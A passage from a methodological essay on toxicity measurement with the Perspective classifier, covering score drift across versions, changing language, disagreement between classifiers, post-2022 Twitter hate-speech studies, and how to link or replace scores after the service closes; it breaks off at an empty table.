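where p is the share of toxic posts among those people wrote, and s₁ and s₀ are the shares of toxic and harmless posts that survive until collection. Researchers want to know p, but s₁, s₀ and the classifier's two error rates can also change from year to year. Deletion can push the trend either way. If a researcher collects all the years at once, the oldest posts have had the longest time to disappear, so toxicity can seem to rise towards the present.

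### Old scores in new comparisons

The best evidence of instrument drift in Perspective comes from *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, by Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023). In February 2023, they rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test for language models, whose published scores date from before September 2020. The test consists of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's score range. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation.

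| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts give a net fall of 46% (10,068 of 21,744). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Other attributes changed more than toxicity, especially threat and severe toxicity.

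Many of the new scores were clearly better. A prompt that began by explaining that arthropods are invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and one about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The prompts whose scores rose most contained slurs or inventive swearing that the old version had missed. But scores from a better classifier still can't be validly compared with scores from a worse one.

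Scores for a random sample of web text would probably have changed less. *RealToxicityPrompts* selected sentences by their old scores, so its dataset has a far higher share of high-scoring sentences than the web does. Some had high scores only because the old version of the classifier got them wrong, and any new version with different errors would score those lower.

Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the old models' results. In April 2023 they rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. HELM's main measure of toxicity, the share of outputs that Perspective flags, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. In the ranking from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although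 its share stayed at 9.6%.

Many models in the lower half of the ranking are only a point or two apart, so small changes easily reorder them. The least toxic models hardly moved. But HELM had been running for only about six months, and its users could not tell that the results came from different versions of Perspective.

Comparing a new method's toxicity scores with scores copied from an older paper can show an improvement where there is none. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a published toxicity of 33.2% (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts). When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. A new method exactly as toxic as UDDIA, scored at that time, would also get 23.6%, and would seem to cut toxicity by 29% if compared with the published 33.2%.

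Multiplying old scores by a constant can't correct for the update, because the update affected some methods more than others. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than it had when it was published, and a method called DAPT looked better.

Researchers can also mix versions within a single evaluation. They usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many keep the prompts' published labels while scoring the continuations with the current version. Their "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods, which rarely lead to toxic continuations, so the models look safer than they are. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' toxicity scores rose again, mostly for toxic prompts.

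### One version, changing language

Researchers can prevent changes to the classifier from affecting the comparison by scoring every year's texts with the same version of it. Changes in language can still affect the scores, because the classifier was trained on texts from a particular period and may score texts from that period most accurately.

The change that causes the most trouble is when a word gains a derogatory sense but keeps its ordinary one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 such English words in *HALTT*, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". A classifier trained before the change will miss the insult, and one that learns to react to the word may flag ordinary uses, such as "snowflake" in a comment about the weather. They also cite a test by Florio and co-authors (2020) in which the F1 of hate speech classifiers dropped by more than 10–15% on texts written far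 from the training period.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models, including Perspective, detected hate speech in 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models had a lower F1 for hateful posts at the end of the period and a higher F1 for harmless ones. The paper suggests that the models rely on older meanings of words such as "gammon", which means a kind of ham but has also become a political insult in Britain.

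A simpler explanation for their figures is that hateful posts became rarer in the dataset. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it called every post harmless, its F1 for harmless posts was 2h / (1 + h), where h is the share of posts that were harmless. This F1 was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, the F1 for them falls even if a model's error rates stay the same. Di Bonaventura and colleagues illustrate the decline with mT0-large, whose F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Its F1 would have fallen to 0.38 even if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels.

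Perspective's F1 for hateful posts varied between 0.35 and 0.51. The same arithmetic implies that it caught about 35% of hateful posts in 2017 and 34% in 2022, and wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless ones in both years. In the years between, the share of hateful posts it caught ranged from 23% to 43%. Some of this variation is surely chance, because each year has few hateful posts, but real swings of that size would badly distort a comparison of neighbouring years. The test shows no steady decline in Perspective's accuracy, but five years is a short period, and Jigsaw may have trained the model on texts from those years.

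In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a word coined or given a new meaning between 2020 and 2023. Perspective's classification changed for only 2.9% of the sentences. But the replacements were mostly words such as "doomscrolling", so the experiment provides little evidence about how Perspective classifies new insults.

The size of language drift therefore remains uncertain. A low estimate for one five-year period on Reddit isn't enough to justify comparing toxicity scores across decades or platforms.

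### Eight platforms over 34 years

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared toxicity over time in about 500 million comments written between 1989 and 2023 on Usenet (an early system of discussion groups), Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Telegram, Gab and Voat. It counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6.

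Avalle and colleagues found that longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments in almost all of their 25 datasets, but toxicity stayed roughly level from the beginning of a conversation to the end. The number of different people per comment fell as conversations went on, by about the same amount in toxic and non-toxic conversations. They conclude that toxicity doesn't generally drive people out of a discussion, and that these patterns have persisted for three decades despite changes in platforms and social norms.

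Their case for comparability rests partly on comparing the direction of a trend, which is whether toxicity rises with the length of a conversation in each dataset. Perspective therefore doesn't have to catch the same share of abuse in 1995 as in 2020. If it misses more of the old abuse but misses it equally in short and long conversations, the rise will look smaller but won't reverse. They also define toxicity by current standards, so flagging an old comment that few people objected to at the time isn't an error. They found similar results with a lower threshold and with other classifiers.

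The researchers tested the Usenet data separately, because words common in the 1990s may be rare in Perspective's training texts. They assumed that a fixed share m of the comments Perspective labelled non-toxic were in fact toxic. They relabelled that share at random and recalculated the trend, repeating this 500 times for each value of m. Only the trend for newsgroups on the topic "talk" was sensitive to small error rates.

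This test is too easy to pass. If a share r of comments at some conversation length was toxic before the relabelling, the new share is on average

r + m(1 − r) = m + (1 − m)r

so every slope simply shrinks by the factor 1 − m. With m = 0.05, the slope keeps 95% of its size. Random relabelling can blur a weak trend but can't reverse one. The dangerous errors are those that become more or less common as conversations get longer, as Claude Haiku's false alarms did with reply depth, and the test leaves these out. It also assumes that Perspective never wrongly flags a Usenet comment, although a word that has become an insult since the 1990s could produce exactly that mistake.

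The evidence from the early internet is also thin. All the comments from before 2006 come from Usenet, which supplied 5.7 million comments, about 1% of the total. Toxicity fell with conversation length in the Usenet politics data, and the talk data failed the error test. This leaves two Usenet topics, conspiracy and news, with about 900,000 comments between them. The Usenet data end in 2005, so any difference between the periods before and after could be a difference between platforms.

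The pattern is well supported for social media since the late 2000s, but much less so for the 1990s. The finding about participation is safer in one respect, because counting the people in a conversation doesn't require a classifier.

Avalle and colleagues also report that toxic comments made up 5–9% of the total on Usenet and 7–8% on Twitter, but their argument doesn't support comparing these figures. The similar shares would show that people are about as abusive now as they were in Usenet's time only if Perspective had the same error rates on both platforms. Twitter also removed some abusive posts, while Usenet had no central moderation, so people on Twitter may have written considerably more abuse than the surviving posts contain.

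### A decade of politicians' tweets

Frimer and colleagues claim that the level of toxicity in tweets by members of the US Congress rose. The tweets' average Perspective toxicity score, on a scale of 0 to 100, increased by 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019.

The way they collected the tweets probably exaggerated this rise. Twitter's interface returned at most the latest 3,240 tweets from an account, so the early years lack many tweets from the most active politicians, who also tended to be less civil. Frimer and colleagues therefore fitted a model that compares politicians with themselves,

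scoreᵢₜ = aᵢ + b × year + εᵢₜ

where aᵢ is the usual level of politician i and b is the average change per year. The estimate of b fell from 0.33 to 0.23 points a year. About 30% of the original trend thus came from changes in whose tweets were in the data, and the rest remained. The model can't bring back deleted tweets, however, and politicians have had more time to remove embarrassing ones from 2009 than from 2019.

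Instrument drift is unlikely to explain much of the rise. Frimer and colleagues scored one text per second, so scoring the 1.29 million congressional tweets would have taken about 15 days. They don't give the scoring dates, but an update to the classifier during those two weeks could have created a trend only if they had scored the tweets roughly in order of year.

They report four further checks. Human judgments of incivility correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.63. Three other tools, which detect hate speech, uncivil words and swearing, generally showed a rise too. Perspective's scores also rose in a sample of about a million tweets by ordinary Americans, but politicians' scores still rose by 0.22 points a year in a model that controlled for this rise. The scores showed no increase for speeches in Congress between 1995 and 2020 or for presidential debates between 1976 and 2016.

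The last two checks best guard against language drift. If Perspective simply gave higher scores to recent wording, scores for ordinary people's tweets and speeches in Congress should have risen too. The comparison with ordinary users removes any change that affects all tweets equally, and the flat trend in speeches makes it less likely that new political topics alone raised the scores. Neither check is conclusive, because politicians tweet differently from ordinary people and speak more formally in debates than they write on Twitter.

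The correlation of 0.63 is weaker support than it seems because it measures how well Perspective ranks texts overall, not whether its errors stayed the same from 2009 to 2019. To check that, researchers would have to compare the scores with human judgments separately for each year. In a later test by Gervais and colleagues, Perspective was also poor at identifying uncivil congressional tweets. The averages are far below any usual threshold, so slightly higher scores on many harmless tweets could produce a rise of 2.7 points. Words about violence and identity raise Perspective's scores, and a harsh news year would have contained more of them. Frimer and colleagues attribute part of the rise to tweets that addressed or discussed Donald Trump.

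Part of their study avoids this problem. They propose that politicians learned incivility from the likes and retweets it brought them. To test this, they predicted the average score of a politician's next 50 tweets from two things: the average score of the last 50, and how strongly incivility was associated with likes in those 50. Politicians became less civil after periods in which their uncivil tweets had drawn more likes than their civil ones. The test compares neighbouring tweets from the same account, so slow changes in language over a decade can hardly affect it, but a heated news story could still raise both the likes and the scores.

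The tweets probably became less civil, since several checks show the same trend. The 23% figure is less certain, as are comparisons between consecutive years.

### Ways to repair a trend

The simplest remedy is to score all the texts again within a few days and discard the old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend this whenever earlier authors have released their texts, and advise treating unreleased texts as impossible to compare. Rescoring removes instrument drift if the provider makes no update during those days. It does not correct for language drift, and it works only for texts that researchers have kept.

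Researchers who can't rescore everything can use an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts that they score again at regular intervals. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM do this each time they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the anchor scores have changed. In the forum example, a researcher could keep 2,000 random posts from 2018 and score them with both versions of the classifier. The flag rate on these posts would fall from 6.9% to 5.9%, so the new version would account for about one percentage point (give or take 0.4) of the 2.1-point fall.

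An anchor set is better for detecting a change in the classifier than for correcting for it. The correction is right only if the anchor texts resemble the texts in the study, since an update can change the scores of some kinds of text much more than others. Anchor texts also can't reveal language drift, because their wording never changes.

Correcting the flag rate for each year requires fresh human labels from that year to estimate the classifier's error rates, just as each community needs its own error rates. Even 4,000 labels per year leave these estimates imprecise. At a prevalence of 5%, they include about 200 toxic posts. If the classifier catches 80% of these in one year and 70% in another, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

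Human judgments of abusive language also shift between labelling sessions, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), a paper on how programs should divide decisions with people whose accuracy changes. If raters label posts from 2018 in spring and posts from 2024 in autumn, a change in the raters will look like a change in the posts. Researchers can avoid this by mixing posts from all years in every session and hiding the dates. The raters will then judge every post by today's standard, and they may not recognise old slang. Researchers can no longer collect the reactions that ordinary readers would have had to a post in 1995.

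Researchers can also use a second measure that doesn't depend on a classifier. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) studied nearly 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. People who joined Reddit before about 2013 became less toxic the longer they stayed, while later arrivals became more toxic. The share of comments with more downvotes than upvotes showed the same reversal, but around 2015. Updates to Perspective can't explain the pattern in the votes, though users may have changed what they downvote.

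Blumer and Kleinberg also show why researchers should record when they scored their texts. Their Reddit scores date from August 2023 to February 2024, whereas their Wikipedia scores came with an older dataset from 2018 or before. Readers can tell from these dates that the two sets of scores may come from different versions of the classifier, so the sites' average scores aren't comparable, although the direction of the trend within each site may be. They can't identify the versions from the dates, because Jigsaw told users that it couldn't announce every update.

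### The archive and what it can't replace

Hartmann and colleagues have, in effect, built a very large anchor set. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of 6,162,826 texts. Most of the texts that failed were in languages Perspective doesn't support. For each text, the archive lists the six main scores, the language and the time of the request.

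The collection includes *RealToxicityPrompts*, so researchers can compare that dataset's scores from 2020 with those from 2026. It also includes nearly two million Civil Comments and the random tweets from *HateDay*, both labeled by people. Researchers can use these to estimate the final Perspective model's error rates, or score the same texts with another tool and compare the results.

The archive doesn't contain the texts, for legal and privacy reasons. Users have to get them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. The archive also has no version numbers for the classifier, so an update during the 14 weeks of scoring could have gone unnoticed.

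A more serious limit is the kind of text it covers. Most of the texts come from collections for testing classifiers or language models. Only three of the 77 datasets, with about 15,000 texts in total, come from studies that used Perspective to measure online discourse. These three do not include the congressional tweets or the comments from Avalle and colleagues' eight platforms. An anchor set of test sentences and crowdsourced comments may be a poor guide to how an update affected the scores of politicians' tweets.

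When Perspective closes, researchers won't be able to score any more text with it. They won't be able to add 2027 to an existing series, or rescore a series whose authors used different versions in different years. If authors published only yearly averages, nobody will be able to check whether a jump coincided with an update. Researchers also won't be able to test new suspicions by, for instance, removing a word from an election year's tweets and scoring them again to see whether the word had raised the scores.

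Some of these checks were never possible, because Perspective always scored texts with its current models. Even in 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues couldn't run the 2020 version on new texts. They could show that the scores had changed, but not when or in how many steps. Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to release its models, but that would solve this problem only if the release included the old versions.

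Researchers with an unfinished series can rescore all of it before the service closes, which would give them consistent scores up to 2026.

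## Comparing results from different tools

After Perspective closes, new findings will come from other classifiers, and readers will compare them with a decade of findings based on Perspective. Two classifiers can disagree about a comment because they measure different things, because one has a stricter threshold, or because one of them is wrong. When they agree, they may both be right or may share a mistake.

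### Four classifiers that rarely agree

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, compared the classifiers that come with four safety tests for language models. They collected responses from five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and ran every response through all four classifiers. They calculated Cohen's kappa for each of the six pairs of classifiers on each test. Of the 24 values, 22 were below 0.20 and 13 were below 0.03.

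These figures look alarming, but the developers built the classifiers for different jobs.

| Classifier | Test it belongs to | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Toxic language |
| A RoBERTa model | ToxiGen | Hate speech, including hate without slurs |
| A Llama 2 model | HarmBench | Whether the model carried out a harmful request |
| A Longformer model | Do-Not-Answer | Whether the model refused a harmful request |

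A chatbot that politely explains how to break into a house fails HarmBench's test, but the explanation contains no offensive language for Perspective to flag. The two highest kappas were for pairs of classifiers with similar tasks. The Llama 2 and Longformer classifiers, which both judge how a model handles a harmful request, had a kappa of 0.38. Perspective and the ToxiGen classifier, which both look for offensive language, had a kappa of 0.33. Gugg and colleagues suspect that shared training data or similar designs explain these two values, but similar tasks seem a simpler explanation.

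The study gives good reason not to treat the four tests as interchangeable measures of safety. It is much weaker evidence about whether two toxicity classifiers would agree on social media posts. It covers only English, and no people labelled the responses. Without human labels, it can't show which classifier was right when two disagreed. Kappa also can't be high when classifiers flag very different shares of responses, as these did. On its own test, Perspective flagged at most 5.9% of any model's answers to toxic prompts, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 89% of one model's answers on its test.

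### How much disagreement comes from thresholds

Avalle and colleagues checked their Perspective results with two other classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP (a hate speech classifier from a European research project). Yue and Vance ran both on their own 1.25 million news comments with the same settings. Detoxify flagged 3.8% of the comments and IMSYPP flagged 37.3%, while the human raters had called 7.6% toxic.

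Even if IMSYPP flagged every comment that Detoxify flagged, the two would disagree about the other 33.5%. They would agree on 66.5% of comments, and chance alone would produce agreement on 61.7%, so the highest possible kappa is

(0.6650 − 0.6173) / (1 − 0.6173) = 0.12

Two classifiers could thus rank the comments in exactly the same order and still have a kappa that most researchers would call negligible.

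Two tools can flag very different shares of comments even at the same threshold. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, tested five tools on 6,533 comments that programmers had written about each other's code. Two of the tools, Perspective and a neural network called DPCNN, both used a threshold of 0.5. Their error rates imply that Perspective flagged 38% of the comments and DPCNN 8%, so the kappa between them could be at most 0.25. The actual kappa was 0.225, which means Perspective must have flagged about 95% of the comments that DPCNN flagged. Nearly all of their disagreement came from Perspective being stricter at 0.5.

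Different flag rates can also change the size of a finding. Yue and Vance measured how much the toxic share of an article's comments rises each time the number of comments doubles.

| Labels | Rise at the usual threshold (percentage points) | Rise at the raters' flag rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| IMSYPP | 1.58 | 0.34 |
| All seven classifiers tested | 0.15 to 1.58 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
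| Human raters | – | 0.32 |

At the usual settings, the estimates from Detoxify and IMSYPP differ tenfold. To match the flag rates, Yue and Vance ranked all comments by each classifier's score and flagged the top 7.6%. Both estimates then nearly equalled the human result.

A lenient threshold makes the rise steeper because it adds borderline comments, which some raters but not most call toxic, and these are more common in large discussions. Yue and Vance showed this using only the raters' votes. They flagged the comments with the highest shares of toxic votes until they had flagged 22% of the total, as many as Claude Haiku had. The rise was then 0.93 points per doubling, nearly three times the majority-vote figure. Haiku's figure was 1.43. More than half of the gap between Haiku and the raters' majority therefore comes from how many comments Haiku flags, and the rest from which ones.

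Avalle and colleagues reported "general agreement" between Perspective and the two other tools, and very similar results when they applied all three to a further dataset. The news comments support their finding on the direction of the trend, since toxicity rises with the number of comments under all seven classifiers at both settings. But the comments also show that two tools can agree on the direction and still produce very different estimates of how steep the rise is.

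To match a classifier to the raters, researchers need enough human labels to estimate the raters' flag rate. They can match two classifiers to each other without any labels, but then the common flag rate is arbitrary. In either case, they have to use one threshold per classifier for the whole collection. If they set a separate threshold for each community, every community would have the same flag rate, and the differences they wanted to study would disappear.

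### What matching doesn't fix

Matching a tool's flag rate to the raters' changes how many comments it flags but not the order in which it ranks them. On the same news comments, Yue and Vance also measured how toxicity changes with the length of a single reply thread. The raters' labels showed a rise of 0.15 points per doubling of thread length. IMSYPP showed a rise of 0.35 points at its usual setting and a fall of 0.20 points at the raters' flag rate. Matching turned an overestimate into a result in the wrong direction, probably because IMSYPP gives a disproportionate share of its highest scores to comments in short threads.

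Comparisons between communities have the same problem. In the news comment data, 14 sites have at least 1,000 comments each, which makes 91 possible pairs. For 74 of these pairs, the human labels show with 95% confidence which site is more toxic. Haiku ordered 16 of the 74 incorrectly, and a hate speech model from Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, ordered 19 incorrectly. Random guessing would get about 37 wrong.

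Haiku's reversals might partly reflect its high flag rate, because Yue and Vance used its ordinary answers for this test. Flag rate can't explain the hate speech model's reversals, because that model flagged exactly as many comments as the raters did. Some of its reversals may not be mistakes. Suppose readers of site A constantly insult each other but rarely attack ethnic or religious groups, while readers of site B rarely insult each other but often attack such groups. Site A can then be more toxic and site B more hateful, and no choice of threshold will make the two rankings agree.

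Three classifiers trained partly on these raters' labels did far better, and none reversed more than one pair. That result shows how well they learned these raters' judgments, so we can't use it to predict how they would rank sites whose comments other people labelled.

### Hate speech on Twitter after the sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. Outside researchers soon reported more hate speech on the platform, while the company, using figures that measured something different, said that people were seeing less of it.

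The simplest method was to count slurs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in December 2022 that slurs against Black and transgender people had increased by about 60%. Its method, as quoted by Social Media Today, counted every mention of a slur in English-language tweets, including retweets. The count therefore includes tweets that quote a slur to condemn it and tweets by people who use one to describe themselves.

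In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) combined a word list with a toxicity classifier. They took 49 words from hate forums on Reddit and collected tweets containing any of them during five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They kept the tweets that Perspective scored above 0.7 for toxicity, then removed those it scored above 0.3 for sexual content, because many of the toxic tweets were pornographic. To allow for changes in overall activity, they also counted tweets containing the word "thing". Hateful tweets roughly doubled after Musk bought Twitter, while the number of tweets containing "thing" stayed stable.

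In *X under Musk's leadership*, a follow-up covering the period to June 2023, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) dropped a slur against disabled people from the word list because users often aimed it at people outside that group. The weekly number of hateful posts in their sample averaged about 50% more after the sale than before, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. They also read random samples of 100 posts from before and after the Perspective filter was applied, and found that 44 of the unfiltered posts were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of the filtered ones. A raw count of slurs can still show a trend correctly if the harmful share of those posts stays the same, but a public argument about slurs could easily change that share.

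The company counted views, or impressions. According to The Hindu, it worked with Sprinklr, a software vendor, which searched all English tweets from January and February 2023 for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 tweets. Sprinklr then used a model to identify which of these were hate speech, and the company reported that hate speech received 67% fewer impressions. The company also said that most uses of slurs are not hate speech, which fits what Hickey and colleagues found when they read unfiltered posts. Fortune (2023) reports that the company said later that year that 99.99% of impressions were of "healthy" content.

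| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Mentions of slurs | To December 2022 | Up about 60% |
| Hickey and colleagues, first study | Posts with a listed word and a high toxicity score | 2022 | Roughly doubled |
| Hickey and colleagues, second study | The same, without one word | January 2022 to June 2023 | Up about 50% |
| Sprinklr, for Twitter | Views of tweets with a slur that its model judged hateful | January and February 2023 | 67% fewer views |

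These results can all be true. If the number of hateful posts rises from 1,000 to 1,500 and average views per post fall from 100 to 50, total views fall from 100,000 to 75,000. With 50% more posts, total views fall if average views per post drop by more than a third.

Sprinklr's figures cover two months after the sale, so they can compare different kinds of tweets but can't show a change since Musk took over. The 99.99% figure doesn't show a change either, and it means that 100,000 of every billion views are of unhealthy content.

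In December 2022, Musk wrote that views of hate speech were continuing to decline. Hickey and colleagues had no data on views from before he bought Twitter, so they used likes instead. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70% (their abstract calls this a doubling), and average likes per post rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7. This is some evidence against Musk's claim, but likes are an imperfect substitute for views, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between the two in the 2023 data. Likes could rise while views fell if the platform showed hateful posts to fewer people, but mainly to people who agreed with them. The company could settle the matter by publishing its view counts and the method behind them.

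A rise in the number of hateful posts that researchers collect doesn't prove that people wrote more of them. Many of the staff who removed such posts left after Musk bought Twitter, so a larger share may have stayed up long enough to be collected. The rise began shortly before Musk took over, and Hickey and colleagues don't attribute it to any policy.

The slur counts, both studies by Hickey and colleagues, and Sprinklr's analysis all started from a list of words, so they miss hate speech that contains none of those words. In a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), Twitter users objected that Sprinklr's analysis left out hate speech without slurs and that the company had not published its list. The first objection applies equally to the word-list studies that found a rise. Digital Planet's *Hate Speech on Elon Musk's Twitter* looked more broadly, at antisemitic,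 anti-LGBTQ+ and racist narratives between March 2022 and January 2023, and also found that each had increased.

### When agreement isn't independent evidence

Researchers often run a second classifier to confirm a result. How much this helps depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and two tools each catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. Either tool alone flags 400 toxic and 475 harmless comments, so 46% of its flags are correct. The table shows the comments that both tools flag.

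| How the tools' errors are related | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 320 | 24 | 93% |
| Half of the false alarms are the same | 320 | 238 | 57% |
| All errors are the same | 400 | 475 | 46% |

A comment that two tools both flag is almost certainly toxic if their errors are unrelated, but the second tool adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first.

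Sarker and colleagues' results show that agreement between tools can be misleading. Of their five tools, Perspective and STRUDEL agreed most on the code comments, with a kappa of 0.78, but STRUDEL uses Perspective's score as one of its inputs. The next pair, DPCNN and BFS, had a kappa of 0.60, and both were trained on Jigsaw's competition data. None of these four tools had a kappa above 0.35 with the human labels.

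The tools often failed on the same words. Programmers "kill" processes, remove "dead" code and "dump" data, and most of the tools classified such comments as toxic. The exact kappas would differ in ordinary code reviews, because the researchers deliberately included many comments with high Perspective scores.

Many of the tools researchers use to check Perspective are related to it in this way. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so its agreement with Perspective is weak support for Avalle and colleagues' findings. IMSYPP's agreement on the direction of the trend is better evidence, because its developers used a different definition. Hickey and colleagues' second study found about the same rise in hateful posts with Perspective's identity attack score as with its toxicity score. This is a useful check on the choice of score, but both scores come from the same provider, and the researchers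 applied them to posts they had found with the same word list.

The problem is more serious in research on language models, where developers have used Perspective at several stages of the same process. Hartmann and colleagues describe how this works:

- Developers use Perspective to filter the training text. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this, DeepMind in a 2021 paper by Welbl and co-authors.
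- Researchers use Perspective's scores as labels, both for test collections such as *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman and co-authors, 2020) and to train methods such as DExperts, which steers a model away from toxic text.
- They then use Perspective to grade the text that the resulting models write.

A language model can improve more on a toxicity test than it does in reality if the classifier that scores the test was also used to filter the training data. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic sentences in every 1,000. Perspective detects the 60 that contain insults or slurs and misses the 40 that are polite but bigoted. Developers remove everything Perspective flags from the training data, and the new model writes only 10 sentences with insults or slurs but still writes 40 polite, bigoted ones. Perspective's count falls from 60 to 10, or 83%, while the actual number of toxic sentences falls from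 100 to 50, or 50%.

Because of false alarms, the filter removes a disproportionate share of harmless text in African-American English and by LGBTQ+ people. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Xu and co-authors (2021), argue that models trained on the remaining text become worse at understanding these communities. Perspective's scores can't reveal this loss, because a model that never writes in a dialect produces no text in that dialect for Perspective to flag.

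The mechanism is convincing, but the size of its effect is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on qualitative evidence. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare Perspective's scores with ratings by people who know the dialects and can recognise polite bigotry.

### Whether results from different tools are comparable

One position is that researchers can compare the direction of findings from different tools but not their size. The best test of this is by Yue and Vance, who compared 471 estimates from classifiers and language models with estimates from human labels, across seven sets of conversations. Of the 471, 23 (5%) were statistically significant in the opposite direction to the human estimate, and 31 were significant where the human labels showed no significant effect. But 74% differed from the human estimate by more than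 a quarter of its size.

The direction of a result therefore holds across tools much more often than its size does. There are exceptions, including Haiku's rise in toxicity with reply depth. A direction is most believable when it holds at matched flag rates and under tools trained on different people's labels.

On a stricter view, results from different tools are comparable only if researchers tie both to the same kind of human labels. The site rankings support this view, because two tools with equal flag rates still disagreed about which sites were worse. If one team uses Perspective and another uses a language model, each can have raters label a random sample of its own posts and use those labels to correct its estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. Both corrected figures then estimate the raters' judgments, so it no longer matters that the tools differ. The two teams still need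 similar raters, the same instructions and the same rule for combining votes, because even a change in the number of raters per comment can alter the size of a finding.

This standard is right for claims about how much abuse there is, though many old studies can no longer meet it. It is stricter than necessary for the claim that toxicity rises with the number of comments, which held for all seven classifiers.

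### Linking scores through shared texts

A third approach is to have two tools score the same texts, then use the results to convert one tool's scores into the other's. Exam boards do something similar when they convert marks from one version of a test to another. Hartmann and colleagues intend their archive of 5.9 million Perspective scores partly as a fixed baseline for successors, and its texts could be used for this kind of conversion.

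The usual method matches percentiles. If F(s) is the share of the shared texts that Perspective scores at or below s, and G is the same function for the new tool, the new score that corresponds to s is

link(s) = G⁻¹(F(s))

For example, the scores might be distributed like this:

| Share of shared texts above the score | Perspective | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 6% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
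| 2% | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Researchers who used to count posts above 0.70 on Perspective would now count posts above 0.42 on the new tool. This conversion matches the two tools' flag rates at every threshold rather than at just one. It needs no human labels, so it also carries over any errors in Perspective's flag rates.

A link between two tools' scores works if the tools rank texts in a similar order and the new texts resemble the texts both tools scored. It can fail even when the overall flag rates match. The hate speech model that reversed 19 pairs of sites, a quarter of the total, had the same flag rate as the raters across the whole collection but ranked texts differently. Percentile matching will produce a conversion table for any two tools, even if one of them measures something unrelated to toxicity.

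The link can also fail on a new kind of text. Suppose both tools flag 6% of the shared texts at the linked thresholds, but on a forum where many people mention that they are gay, Perspective flags 9% of posts and the new tool, which is less sensitive to the word "gay", flags 5%. If researchers switch tools in January 2027, toxicity on the forum will immediately seem to fall by four percentage points. The archive offers little protection against this because it consists mostly of test collections.

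Language models that answer in words are hard to link to other measures. Haiku flagged 22% of the news comments when both "toxic" and "very toxic" answers counted, and 0.9% when only "very toxic" counted, while the raters flagged 7.6%. Yue and Vance had to ask for a rating from 0 to 100 to match the raters' rate.

Researchers can test a link before relying on it by setting aside some of the shared texts, converting their scores, and comparing the two tools' flag rates separately for each platform, language, group and year. If the rates match overall but differ between groups, the link is unsafe for comparing those groups. The best shared texts are a random sample of the study's own posts. For the forum in the example, scoring such a sample with both tools would reveal the four-point gap, and researchers could then fit a separate link for that forum.

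A formula for converting Perspective scores to another tool's, if built on the 2026 archive, won't work for scores from 2019, because Perspective has changed since then. The formula will also become less reliable as people invent new insults, and nobody can measure by how much once Perspective has closed.

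## What should replace Perspective

Researchers who relied on Perspective disagree about whether they need another tool like it. Hartmann and colleagues want a shared tool that the research field owns. Others use a language model to build a separate measure for each study. Yue and Vance would accept any classifier, even a poor one, as long as human labels back each finding.

### A shared tool that the field owns

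Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, because a company can change or shut down the tools it owns at any time. They derive ten requirements from Perspective's failures. The first five in the table are technical, and the other five concern governance.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What might have gone differently |
|---|---|---|
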